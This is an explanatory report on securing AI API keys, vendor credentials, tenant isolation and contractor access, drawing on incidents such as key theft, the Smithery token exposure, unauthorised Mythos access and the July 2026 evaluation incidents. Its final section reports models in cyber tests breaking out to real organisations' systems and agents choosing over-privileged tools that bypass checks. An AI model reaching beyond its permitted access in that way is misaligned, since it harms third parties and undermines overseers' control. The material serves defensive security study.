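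The cap has to apply to the project because several keys may share a project. Anthropic's *Creating and managing Workspaces in the Claude Console* explains that each key permanently belongs to the workspace where it was created. A customer can give each vendor its own workspace and archive that workspace when the contract ends, which disables all the API keys in it.

Limiting which models a key can call lowers the cost of each stolen request. A program that sorts reviews may need only a small, cheap model. If the stolen keys in the Jet Night case had worked only for a model that cost 2 cents a call, the same 500,000 calls would have cost $10,000. Thieves also tend to want the best models, so a key that can't call them is harder to resell.

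A rate limit restricts how many requests, or how much text, a project can send per minute. The thieves made more than 1,000 calls a minute. A program that normally makes 20 could have a limit of 60, and at $2 a call the eight hours would then have cost about $58,000. That is still a large bill, so a rate limit works best with a cap. Rate limits on single accounts are easy to get around. One attacker in Google's report kept creating and deleting service accounts to avoid them, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. A limit on the whole organisation would have counted those accounts together.

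An IP allowlist, the control that stopped the Drift token at Okta, could also protect a key stored in Console. Before handing over a key, customers should ask whether the provider supports one and whether the vendor publishes its IP addresses.

### Noticing unusual use

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had a model access key stolen in March 2026 and took weeks to notice. A METR researcher had put an AI agent on a personal server, and faulty code in the login page let everyone in. The thief got the key by asking the agent for it. Over three weeks, they used about $600,000 worth of model access, according to METR (2026), though the developer had given METR the credit for free.

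METR gives three reasons for the delay. Its own tests use models so heavily that high volumes and odd error messages seemed normal. Its dashboard did not show everyone the requests the provider had rejected for exceeding the rate limit. And METR wasn't paying, so no bill arrived and no budget ran out, and that kind of key could not be given a spending limit at the time. METR has since added spending alerts where it can and started monitoring its keys for unusual use.

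For a customer like METR, the total amount is a poor signal. It's more useful to compare each key with its own history and look for a model it has never called before, requests at night from a program that runs by day, or a new network address. An alert on new addresses could catch the tiny requests thieves use to test a key, before they have spent anything.

The security company Safeguard advised OpenCode users to create a replacement key before revoking the old one, which avoids an interruption. The Hacker News puts revocation first. Revoking first is better if there are signs of misuse, because at the rate of the Jet Night case every ten minutes of delay would cost over $20,000. If nothing suggests that anyone else has used the key, keeping both keys active briefly is reasonable.

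Revoked keys don't always stop working immediately. The security company Aikido found that deleted Google API keys kept working for up to 23 minutes, according to The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads*. The customer should keep sending requests with the old key until one fails, then check the bill for that period.

### Keys in retired systems

The old system still held working keys when the intruder reached it, although OpenCode was already retiring it. Old systems are attractive targets because few people watch them and companies are reluctant to spend money securing something they will soon shut down. Klue's attackers had also got in with a credential from an abandoned prototype.

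When a vendor retires a system, it can revoke the credentials it issued, but it can't revoke a customer's OpenAI key, only delete its own copy. If the vendor moves customers to a new system and keeps the old one running for a few months as a fallback, every key exists in both systems. The vendor should delete the keys from the old system and its backups on the day the new one takes over. Asking customers to enter a new key in the new system and revoke the old key is safer still, because any forgotten copies then stop working.

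Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, shared records of its users' sessions with Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, an attacker obtained the access key from Fireworks and copied those records, most of them from 2025. Some still contained credentials, which the attacker used to get into Cursor's internal tools. On 29 October 2026, the attacker used a stolen credential to put an altered extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours. If Cursor had deleted the records after a few months, or removed the credentials before sharing them, the access key would have been much less useful to the attacker.

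A customer can ask a vendor which systems it has retired in the past year and when it deleted customers' keys from each. The customer can also check its own provider account for keys that nobody has used for months and revoke them.

### Services that need no stored key

With workload identity, a service like Console would not have to store its customers' keys. An intruder in an old system would find only expired tokens, as long as the customer's rule at the provider did not cover that system. A customer leaving the vendor would delete the rule. Anthropic now supports workload identity for all its model endpoints, and OpenAI accepts workload identities too. The vendor still has to build its service to use them.

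A customer can also set a daily cap at a gateway it runs itself. The manual for Anthropic's gateway includes an example that limits a group of contractors to $100 a day. The cap helps if someone steals a contractor's login, because the thief has to go through the gateway. If the thief gets the provider key behind the gateway, the cap has the same weakness as Console's budgets, so the customer should replace that key with workload identity where possible.

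Neither measure removes the need for a cap at the provider. An intruder who controls the running service can request new tokens just as the service can, and at the rate of the Jet Night case could spend $125,000 with a single one-hour token.

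## Smithery.ai, 2025: one hosting token for thousands of customers' servers

A vendor that runs software for its customers needs its own credentials to start, update and stop that software. Smithery.ai hosts small programs that connect AI applications to outside tools. In June 2025, researchers at GitGuardian found a way to read one of Smithery's credentials, which controlled more than 3,000 applications.

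The programs follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to other services. An MCP server for a search engine, for instance, takes a query from the application, passes it to the search engine and returns the results. It usually needs the user's API key to do this. Programmers can run such a server themselves or submit its source code to Smithery, which builds the server and runs it for anyone who wants to connect.

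### From the build service to 3,243 applications

Smithery let programmers choose some of the settings for building their servers but did not check one of these settings properly. A submitted project could therefore read unrelated files on the build machine. One file held a token for Fly.io, the cloud platform where Smithery ran the servers.

The build machine needed the token to upload finished servers to a store at Fly.io. Fly.io used the same type of token for accessing the store and for controlling running machines, and only a token's permissions determined which of these it allowed. Smithery's token allowed both. GitGuardian used it to list 3,243 applications, most of them MCP servers and some of them parts of Smithery's own infrastructure. GitGuardian could also run commands on the machines hosting these applications, with full administrator rights.

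GitGuardian then recorded the traffic to one server and found a user's API key for the search engine Brave. The same method could have worked on the other servers, most of which relied on fixed API keys rather than OAuth, against MCP's guidance. GitGuardian estimates that thousands of users' secrets were accessible. Nobody has published an exact number, and 3,243 is a count of applications, not customers.

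GitGuardian reported the flaw on 13 June, three days after finding it. Smithery replied the same day, replaced the token on 14 June and completed the repair on 15 June. GitGuardian published its account in October and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

As in LiteLLM's pipeline, a build step could read a credential that granted more access than the step needed. A token restricted to adding new servers to the store would not have given access to the running ones. The restriction would also have to prevent overwriting existing servers, or an intruder could replace a popular one with an altered copy.

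### Layers of isolation

A vendor can separate its customers, or tenants, in several ways at once:

| Layer | What each customer gets | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A separate service account | A program working for one customer logging in to another's data |
| Storage | A separate database, or a folder with its own access rules | A faulty query returning another customer's files |
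| Encryption keys | A separate key | One stolen key unlocking everyone's data |
| Network | A separate network with no route to the others | A program connecting to another customer's programs |
| Process | A separate virtual machine or container, with its own memory | Code reading what a neighbour on the same machine is working on |

A single service account can defeat all five layers in the table. Suppose a vendor has built every layer but uses one account for its nightly backups. That account can open every folder, decrypt with every key and connect to every network, because the backup would fail otherwise. A thief who copies its credential doesn't have to break out of a virtual machine or exploit a network flaw. Even confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory during processing, offers no protection if the account is allowed to retrieve the decrypted data.

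Researchers from Wiz, a cloud security company, found such credentials at two AI hosts. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes a flaw in NVIDIA software that gives containers access to graphics chips. A container keeps a program apart from its neighbours, but all containers on a machine share the core of its operating system. The flaw let the researchers escape their container and reach the machine underneath, which should have endangered only the customers on that machine. At the cloud company DigitalOcean, however, the machine held credentials that gave access to a cluster of more than 700 machines and to customers' secrets, models and source code. At Replicate, which runs AI models for other companies, the researchers found the password to a central queue of customers' requests. The vendors have since fixed these problems.

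### Three platforms in 2024

Wiz had reached Replicate's queue once before, in a series of tests on AI platforms that it published in 2024. The platforms let customers upload models or training jobs, which can contain code. The researchers signed up as ordinary customers, ran their own code and looked for anything they shared with other customers.

In April 2024, Wiz reported that its researchers had taken on the identity of the machine that ran their model at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. This gave them secrets that could have opened other customers' models. Wiz also reported that, in another part of the service, any customer could overwrite other customers' applications in a shared store.

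Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how its researchers intercepted a request at Replicate and changed the answer. They did not yet have the queue's password, so they used a network connection that their container shared with a program that had already logged in. They tried this only on a second account of their own.

The business software company SAP relied heavily on network restrictions to protect its AI Core service. According to *SAPwned*, once Wiz researchers got past those restrictions, they found that several internal systems required no password. These included file stores sorted by customer ID and a tool that gave full control of the cluster. With that control, the researchers could read the credentials customers had stored for their own cloud accounts. SAP fixed the first flaw within about three weeks, but the researchers got around the fix 12 days later. SAP completed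 the full repair 111 days after the first report.

Wiz says nobody compromised customer data at Replicate or SAP. Wiz had a commercial interest in this research, since Hugging Face later adopted its scanning product, but the vendors acknowledged the flaws.

### Shared services, memory and disks since then

A similar problem has since appeared in ChatGPT, which runs users' code in containers. Containers belonging to different accounts cannot connect to one another, but they could all reach one internal store of software packages and leave notes there for the others to read. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that the security company Check Point used this to move a test victim's emails into another account. The victim first had to use a prompt or shared conversation from the attacker. OpenAI has blocked this method.

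Separate accounts would not have prevented a leak at Cloudflare in 2026, because it involved no credential. From 27 August to 9 September, 155 answers from a model on its Workers AI service contained data from other customers' requests. The software that runs the model overwrites its working memory instead of erasing it between requests, a common practice because it saves time (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus*). Cloudflare had reserved too little memory for the longest prompts. The software should have rejected these prompts, but a bug let them through, and the model read data left over from earlier customers' requests.

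Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) appeared on 26 October, almost seven weeks after the repair. According to Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026), Cloudflare knew about the memory mismatch before launch, but its tests did not check whether the answers were correct. On the day of the repair, its public status page mentioned only "increased errors". In September, Cloudflare (2026) had also disclosed that its Containers service could expose data that earlier programs had left on disk.

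In a simpler failure, 302.ai, which resells access to many AI models, left 17.6 million files from private and corporate users in a storage area open to the public. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* found more than 144,000 chat logs among them, including conversations from one company's customer support bot.

### The accounts a platform creates by default

A customer may also have a powerful service account that it never created. When a company deploys an agent on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI, Google creates and manages an account for the agent. By default, that account could read every file the customer's project kept in Google's storage service, according to Unit 42's *Double Agents*, which The Hacker News (2026) covered in March. If a company kept payroll files in the same project as a sales agent, anyone who took over the agent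 could read them.

The account could also download restricted Google software, though Google told Unit 42 that other controls stop the account from altering the software that customers run. The account's token listed scopes for Gmail and Google Drive, but by default the account lacked the separate permissions needed to use them.

In January, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) found a related problem, described in *Double Agent*. On one Vertex AI service, a user with a read-only role could gain full control of a cluster's main machine and then act as its built-in account, which could change stored files and databases. Google did not dispute that the method worked, but replied that the services were "working as intended" and passed the report to its product team.

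These accounts mainly endanger the customer's own project, not other customers. Customers can reduce this risk by following Google's recommendation to replace the default account on its agent service with one they create and limit to what the agent needs. Both studies examined only Google's platform, so they don't show whether its competitors have safer defaults.

### Two designs for 3,000 customers

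Suppose a vendor hosts one program for each of 3,000 customers. In one design, a single service account with a fixed token manages all the programs and their data. In another, each customer has a separate service account, and that customer's program gets a new token every hour through workload identity.

The harm from a stolen credential depends on how many customers it reaches as well as how long it works. If n is the number of customers and W the thief's window from the earlier formula, the exposure is

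E = n × W.

| Four days before anyone notices | One account for all | One account per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Thief copies one token | 3,000 × 96 = 288,000 customer-hours | 1 × 1 = 1 customer-hour |
| Thief stays inside one customer's program | 288,000 customer-hours, if the program can read the token | 1 × 96 = 96 customer-hours |

In the second row, the intruder can keep requesting new tokens, but the separate account still confines them to one customer.

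In the second design, the system that issues the tokens is a weak point, because whoever controls it can get a token for every customer. It must therefore run on separate machines from customers' code. Smithery lacked this separation, because its build machine held the shared hosting token while building code that strangers had submitted.

The second design also takes more work to operate. With hourly renewal, the vendor issues 72,000 tokens a day, a modest load of just under one per second. But if the issuing system fails, every customer's program loses access within an hour, so the system needs a backup and someone on call to repair it. The vendor must also automate the creation and removal of accounts, because nobody will reliably maintain 3,000 by hand, and regularly check that their permissions still match. Cloud platforms may limit the number of accounts in a project, in which case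 the vendor must spread its customers over several projects.

Some work, such as backups, billing and urgent repairs, still involves all customers. The vendor can split this work into 3,000 small jobs, each with one customer's token, but that takes longer and makes failures harder to trace. Or it can keep a few shared accounts with very narrow permissions. A billing account, for example, needs to count requests but not read them. Shared accounts may be the sensible compromise for a small vendor if it knows which accounts are shared.

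### Possible access and actual theft

GitGuardian proved that someone could have taken over thousands of Smithery's servers, but it did not show that anyone had. The same is true of the Wiz findings. Researchers normally stop once they have shown that one customer's environment can be reached from another's, often using their own accounts.

Finding no evidence of misuse is reassuring only to the extent that the logs would have shown it. Smithery's own software used the same valid Fly.io token, so a thief's commands might have looked routine. GitGuardian does not say which logs anyone checked or how far back they went. A vendor that reports no evidence of misuse should be able to name the logs, the period they cover and what misuse would have looked like in them.

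The Cloudflare leak is different because data did reach other customers, although Cloudflare found no sign that anyone caused this deliberately. There is evidence of theft elsewhere. From July to November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing fake passwords and keys. Strangers then tried to use secrets from prompts sent to at least three of the providers, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. They tried some of the fake Amazon keys within hours. No one had a legitimate reason to try these keys, so this is strong evidence that someone stole the prompts. The test doesn't show whether the thieves crossed from one customer's area to another's or broke into the providers some other way.

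A customer can use the same trick on a small scale by storing a fake key with a vendor and setting an alert for any attempt to use it.

### What to request from a vendor

The most useful document is a diagram of every account that can reach more than one customer's data. For each, it should give the permissions, the lifetime of the credential, the machines that hold it and the person responsible. A vendor that has never drawn one may discover accounts it had forgotten. The customer can also ask for:

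- A report of an isolation test by an outside firm, dated within the past year. The testers should start as an ordinary customer and, if the product allows it, run their own code. The report should cover the build service and shared internal systems, and check whether answers, memory or disks contain another customer's data.
- The result of a second test after the repairs. SAP's first fix shows why this matters.
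- A demonstration with two test customers. The vendor uses the first one's credential to request a dummy file that belongs to the second, and shows both the refusal and the log entry.
- The permissions of any service account that the platform creates by default, and instructions for replacing it.
- An explanation of what separates customers' programs on the same machine. Wiz's Luttwak told TechTarget that containers alone are not a secure enough barrier, and Ben-Sasson and Riancho recommend adding virtual machines or similar protection.

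Some vendors will not release a full test report because it may describe flaws they haven't fixed. They can instead offer a summary with the scope, the dates and the number of open findings. The demonstration with two test customers reveals nothing confidential, so a vendor has little reason to refuse it.

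## Claude Mythos Preview, 2026: a restricted model in a contractor's environment

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for use in securing software. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release because it could find unknown flaws in software and write working programs to exploit them. Members of a private online group say they were using the model the day Anthropic offered it, through a company that did contract work for Anthropic. In this case the AI developer is the customer, and its vendors are contractors whose staff have accounts that can reach its models.

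### What Anthropic confirmed and what the group said

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, together with Project Glasswing, the programme for sharing it. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the programme began with 11 named outside partners (including Apple, Google and Microsoft) and about 40 other organisations.

The first report of outsiders using the model was Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April. It relied on one unnamed person and on documents that Bloomberg had seen. Anthropic responded the next day, as described in CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. The two accounts overlap very little:

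| | Anthropic | The group, through Bloomberg |
|---|---|---|
| Did outsiders use the model? | It was investigating a report that they had | Yes, from 7 April, and they still had access on 21 April |
| By what route? | The report concerned a third-party vendor's environment | One member's access as a contractor |
| How did they find the model? | No explanation | An educated guess at its address, helped by earlier leaks |
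| What was affected? | Nothing detected outside the vendor's environment | They said they had not used it for hacking |

The group's claim of access is well supported by the screenshots and live demonstration it gave Bloomberg, but the evidence for its method is mainly its own account. Anthropic reported finding no effect on its own systems, which does not establish how long outsiders used the model. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, noted that nobody had identified the vendor. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation since.

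Other details came from people with no direct knowledge of the case. Shane Fry of the security company RunSafe told Underhill (*Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, 2026) that the users had reportedly needed only to change a model name. Jeff Brown, quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), spoke of shared credentials. Both explanations are plausible but unconfirmed.

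### Why a secret address does not control access

Developers tend to name model endpoints by a pattern. If a company's last two models had addresses ending in "model-4" and "model-5", a curious person will try "model-6". The group said it knew Anthropic's pattern from earlier models and from data stolen in the Mercor breach. That breach was public by 2 April, five days before the Mythos announcement, so Anthropic had some warning that outsiders might know the pattern.

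A random address would have prevented the guess. Twenty random letters and digits allow about 10³¹ combinations, far too many to try. But every legitimate user has to know the address. Programs keep it in their settings, servers log it, and colleagues paste it into messages. It works like a shared password that nobody treats as secret. The developer can't withdraw it from one person without changing it for everyone, and a request to the right address doesn't show who sent it.

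Underhill's advice to companies includes using addresses that are hard to predict, which is a reasonable extra obstacle. But the group says it also needed the contractor's access, so the address alone wasn't enough. This suggests that the contractor's credential passed authentication and that authorisation then failed in one of two ways, though the public evidence doesn't show which. Either the server never checked whether the credential covered Mythos, or somebody had given the contractor's firm permission to use Mythos and the firm's worker let others in.

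### Checking the person, the model and the request

A server that controls access to a restricted model would handle each call roughly like this:

1. It identifies the caller as a named person or a specific program, and confirms that the account is still active.
2. It reads the name of the model in the request and looks for it on that account's list of permitted models. If the model isn't there, the server refuses.
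3. It checks the conditions of use, such as a registered device, a known network and a limit on the number of requests.
4. It records the person, the model, the time and the decision, and alerts the developer's security team if someone without permission has tried to call a restricted model.

The second step, checking permissions, has to happen on every request. If the server checks them only at login, a worker can log in for a permitted model, change the model name in the next request and reach a restricted model. That flaw would match Fry's description.

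The fourth step treats wrong guesses at model names as a warning sign. Someone looking for an unreleased model will probably try several wrong names first, which an evaluator has no reason to do. The server can also give the same "not found" reply for a forbidden model as for one that doesn't exist, so that someone who guesses a name correctly can't tell.

All of this works only if the developer knows who is making each request. If a contractor's staff share one key, the developer can't block one worker without blocking them all. Accounts also need to record any facts about users that an access rule depends on, such as nationality. Anthropic ran into this problem two months later, on 12 June, when the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two newer models, including the access of foreign employees inside the United States, according to a senators' letter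 published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* reports that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide within hours because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The negotiations that followed took 18 days, CyberScoop reports.

### Accounts for people the developer does not employ

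Contractors need stricter accounts than employees, because the developer doesn't hire them, doesn't manage their computers and may not hear when they leave. Five controls matter most, and they would not all have helped against this group:

| Control | Likely effect in the Mythos case |
|---|---|
| A named account for each worker | Anthropic could have traced the access to one person and closed one account |
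| Permission for listed models only | It would have blocked the group, unless the worker's job included Mythos |
| Expiry on the day the contract ends | None, because the worker was reportedly still employed by the contractor |
| Login only from managed devices | It would have kept the other members from logging in on their own computers |
| Logs sent to the developer | They could have shortened the two weeks of use, if somebody had set an alert |

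Account expiry didn't matter in this case, but it often does. The developer can set an end date when it creates each contractor account, so that access stops even if nobody remembers to remove it. An employee of the developer then has to renew the account for access to continue, ideally after confirming that the person still works on the project. If someone changes jobs halfway through a contract, the contractor should have to report the departure the same day. Brown recommends treating previews of advanced models as seriously as a company's most important systems, including when contractors leave.

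A managed device is a computer that the developer or the contractor configures and controls. With token binding, the server can accept a worker's login only from that device. No login control will prevent a worker from typing in a friend's questions or sharing a screen, but both are much slower than handing over a credential, and every request is recorded under the worker's own name.

The logs deserve the most attention, because the group had access for at least 14 days and a reporter discovered it. In *Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating*, Hart (2026) quotes the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik as saying that Anthropic can log and track the use of its models. Tom's Hardware reports that the group asked for simple things such as websites, and Hart writes that it avoided hacking tasks partly because they might have alerted Anthropic. Monitoring for dangerous prompts would therefore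 have missed the group. A daily comparison of the accounts that had called Mythos with the list of approved users might have exposed the group on the first day, if the worker wasn't on that list.

If only the contractor keeps the logs, the developer has to trust the contractor to read them and to report what may be the contractor's own mistake. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real companies from an outside evaluator's test environment, the first as early as April. Commenting on those incidents, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler observed that control requires logs, but that keeping logs isn't enough if nobody examines them. In a letter published by the Office of Representative Casar (2026), members of Congress asked whether Anthropic had verified the evaluator's environment and whether it had helped design or review the evaluator's logging.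 Any company that lets a contractor work with a sensitive system should be able to answer both questions before the work starts.

A developer can test most of these controls in a few minutes by having a contractor's employee log in with an ordinary account and request a restricted model by its correct name. The server should reject the request, and the developer's own log should record the rejection with the employee's name.

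### Mixpanel: a supplier with little to lose

A breach at a supplier can also do little harm to the customer if the supplier holds little of value. Mixpanel sells software that measures how people use websites, and OpenAI used it on the site where programmers manage their access to OpenAI's models. In November 2025 an attacker got into Mixpanel's systems and exported some customer data. The attack started with a fraudulent text message, according to *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (Jungco, 2025).

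According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the stolen data may have included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser and operating system types, the websites people had come from, and account identifiers. The attacker got no passwords, API keys, prompts, answers or payment details, so OpenAI didn't ask anyone to change a password or replace a key. The remaining danger was phishing, since a thief who knows an OpenAI user's name and email address can write a convincing fake message from OpenAI.

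Drift had been breached three months earlier, and the difference in harm comes mostly from what the two suppliers held. Drift held tokens that gave access to its customers' Salesforce accounts, so the intruder could take data that Drift had never stored. The Mixpanel data gave no access to other accounts, so OpenAI didn't need to respond quickly to limit the loss. That was fortunate, because Mixpanel noticed the attacker on 9 November but didn't hand over the affected data until the 25th.

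OpenAI could probably have sent Mixpanel even less data. Mixpanel needed to tell users apart to count visits and clicks, but a random number does that as well as a name and an email address. If OpenAI alone had kept the list matching numbers to people, the stolen file would have been nearly useless for phishing. After the breach, OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and announced stricter security requirements for all its suppliers. In December it corrected its first notice, which had mentioned only API users, to add that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users.

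The same approach has limits for a contractor that evaluates models, because the contractor can't test a model without access to it. The developer can still decide which models the contractor can use, for how long and through which accounts. It can also keep the names and addresses of unreleased models from contractors who don't work on them, although the Mercor leak shows why it shouldn't rely on the names and addresses staying secret.

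### Each new partner adds accounts

A staged release gives defenders time to fix their software before attackers get similar tools. Mozilla used the Mythos preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). More partners can fix more software, but each one brings accounts that the developer doesn't run. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that a leak was bound to happen. He also concluded that China must already have got in, but the incident provides no evidence of that.

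The argument about numbers is sound, and simple arithmetic shows its force. If each of n people has a small chance p of lending their access to an outsider or losing it to one, the chance of at least one leak is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Anthropic later added roughly 150 organisations to the original 50 or so, as reported in Leodex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*. Suppose, purely for illustration, that p is one in 10,000 and that people act independently:

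| Organisations | Users in each | Users in total | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 3,000 | 26% |
| 200 | 60 | 12,000 | 70% |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 10% |

In this example, limiting the number of users at each partner reduces risk more than limiting the number of partners. Two hundred organisations with five named users each (1,000 people) are safer than 50 with 60 each (3,000 people). If a large software company has too much code for five people to examine, those five can run the model and pass its findings to the hundreds of engineers who need to know about the flaws but don't need access to the model. The work will be slower, and the list of findings will also need protection.

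The partners are also only some of the outsiders with access. CBS News writes that Anthropic uses a small number of outside vendors to develop its models. The group said it gained access through one member's contract work, which Hart describes as evaluating models. Contractor accounts exist before a release begins and may not appear on any list of partners, so the developer has to review them before launch and remove access to the new model from every account that doesn't need it.

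Tech Brew (2026) pointed out in April that there was no complete public list of who had access to Mythos. Brown advises companies to find out which of their important suppliers can use it or a similar model, since an attacker who breaks into one might gain a tool for finding flaws in other companies' software. Companies outside the programme therefore have to ask each supplier whether it has access to such a model, how many of its people have accounts, and who removes those accounts.

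## AI agents as account holders: the July 2026 test incidents and experiments on least privilege

AI agents are harder to restrict than ordinary programs because they are much less predictable. Suppose the manufacturer's sales assistant becomes an agent, and an employee asks it to prepare for a customer meeting. The model decides whether to search the contracts, read the employee's mail or update the customer's record. The administrator has to approve the access needed for all of these actions beforehand, without knowing which ones a particular task will require.

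### What the agents could reach in July 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models in one of its internal security tests had got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The test environment had no direct internet access but could install software through an internal package store, and a previously unknown flaw in that store gave the models a route to the internet. The models also used four accounts on other public services, with credentials that were exposed online.

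Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials used by its services. The company revoked and replaced those credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing other secrets as a precaution.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents across six of those runs. All three involved the test environment of Irregular, an outside evaluator. The environment should have been cut off from the internet, but a misconfiguration left it connected, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew. The models gained access to three real organisations' systems, including credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data.

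The rate of one in 23,500 is a poor guide to how agents behave in ordinary offices, because these tests asked the models to break into something and ran without the usual safeguards. The time to detection, D, is more informative. The earliest incidents date from April and the review began on 23 July, so D was at least 84 days for those incidents. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing themselves.

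Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and published its account five days before OpenAI named its own models as the source. Lowenstein Sandler is therefore wrong about Hugging Face when it writes that the affected companies in both disclosures failed to identify the activity. The law firm does give useful advice that customers should require, by contract, notice of any incident that starts in a vendor's environment and reaches the customer's systems, even if another company runs that environment.

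By the end of August both companies had tightened their networks. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), every organisation that tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards should now run security tests without internet access by default. The only connection allowed is to the model, and the API key stays outside the test environment. The evaluator should verify this setup before every evaluation. Anthropic has also set its own computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. It began most of this internal work before July.

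OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes stronger separation between workloads, so that a break-in at one supporting service should not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI also extended its monitoring. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Monitoring shortens D, and the 30-minute rule limits R, the time taken to stop the misuse.

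### Choosing a stronger tool than the task needs

These changes limit what an agent can reach. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents use the access they already have, particularly whether they pick a powerful tool when a weaker one would do.

The researchers wrote 544 scenarios in eight fields, including healthcare, databases and government. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six simulated tools, three with ordinary permissions and three with broader permissions. In one, the agent has to record that an employee has a new manager. The ordinary tools make the change through the personnel system, with its checks and notifications. The tools with broader permissions bypass those checks, for example by writing directly to the employee database. Two AI models and then human reviewers checked that every tool could complete its task alone, so an agent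 never needs the broader permissions.

The ordinary tools sometimes fail with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The agent has up to five turns, in which it can retry the tool, try another ordinary one, switch to a powerful one or stop. The main measure is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

Six of the eleven agents did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%. For GPT-5.2, at least, most cases followed a failure. It chose a powerful tool first in 5 scenarios, after one ordinary tool had failed in 13 scenarios, and after two had failed in 35. An agent may therefore be most likely during an outage to use permissions that nobody expected it to need.

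General safety training did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. Training against harmful requests cut one model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%, and in a second model that rate rose. Training aimed at privilege worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0% with little loss on general tests.

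The main measure is also lenient. Every ordinary tool works on the second attempt, so an agent that tries each one once and then takes a powerful tool still has no need of it, yet the measure doesn't count this. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran all 544 scenarios on eight models and counted every use of a powerful tool. The table shows the five larger models:

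| Model | Powerful tool too early, original test | Too early, rerun | At any point, rerun | At any point, with labels and an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% | 51.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% | 3.3% |

The labels in the last column are notes that the researchers added to each tool's description, such as "Privilege: administer, cost 8/10". The instruction was to prefer minimum permissions and to retry at the same level after a failure. Labels alone halved Qwen3.5-397B's early use of powerful tools, but its use of them at any point fell only from 77.2% to 73.0%, because it mostly tried the ordinary tools first and then used a powerful one. With both the labels and the instruction, the share of tasks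 it completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

Parkinson and colleagues also tried labels that gave only a tool's response time. These labels did not reduce early use in any of the models, so the effect of the privilege labels came from their content, not from the extra text.

An agent can have a low rate and still do the job poorly. Without the labels or the instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of tasks because it usually stopped and reported the errors. Stopping is safe for access control, but the customer still has to finish the work.

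The exact percentages call for caution because Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.9% in the original test and 12.9% in the rerun, although the five larger models ranked in the same order both times. Real tools are also rarely as interchangeable as the ones tested, and neither study included the strongest models of late 2026. Even so, the rerun is good evidence that instructions and labels are easy improvements that can't replace enforcement. If a task never needs the powerful tool, the customer can withhold it.

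### One token, fifty repositories

In an example from *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026), a programmer connects a coding assistant to GitHub with a classic personal access token that has the broad "repo" scope. The assistant can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the programmer can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs just two read-only tools.

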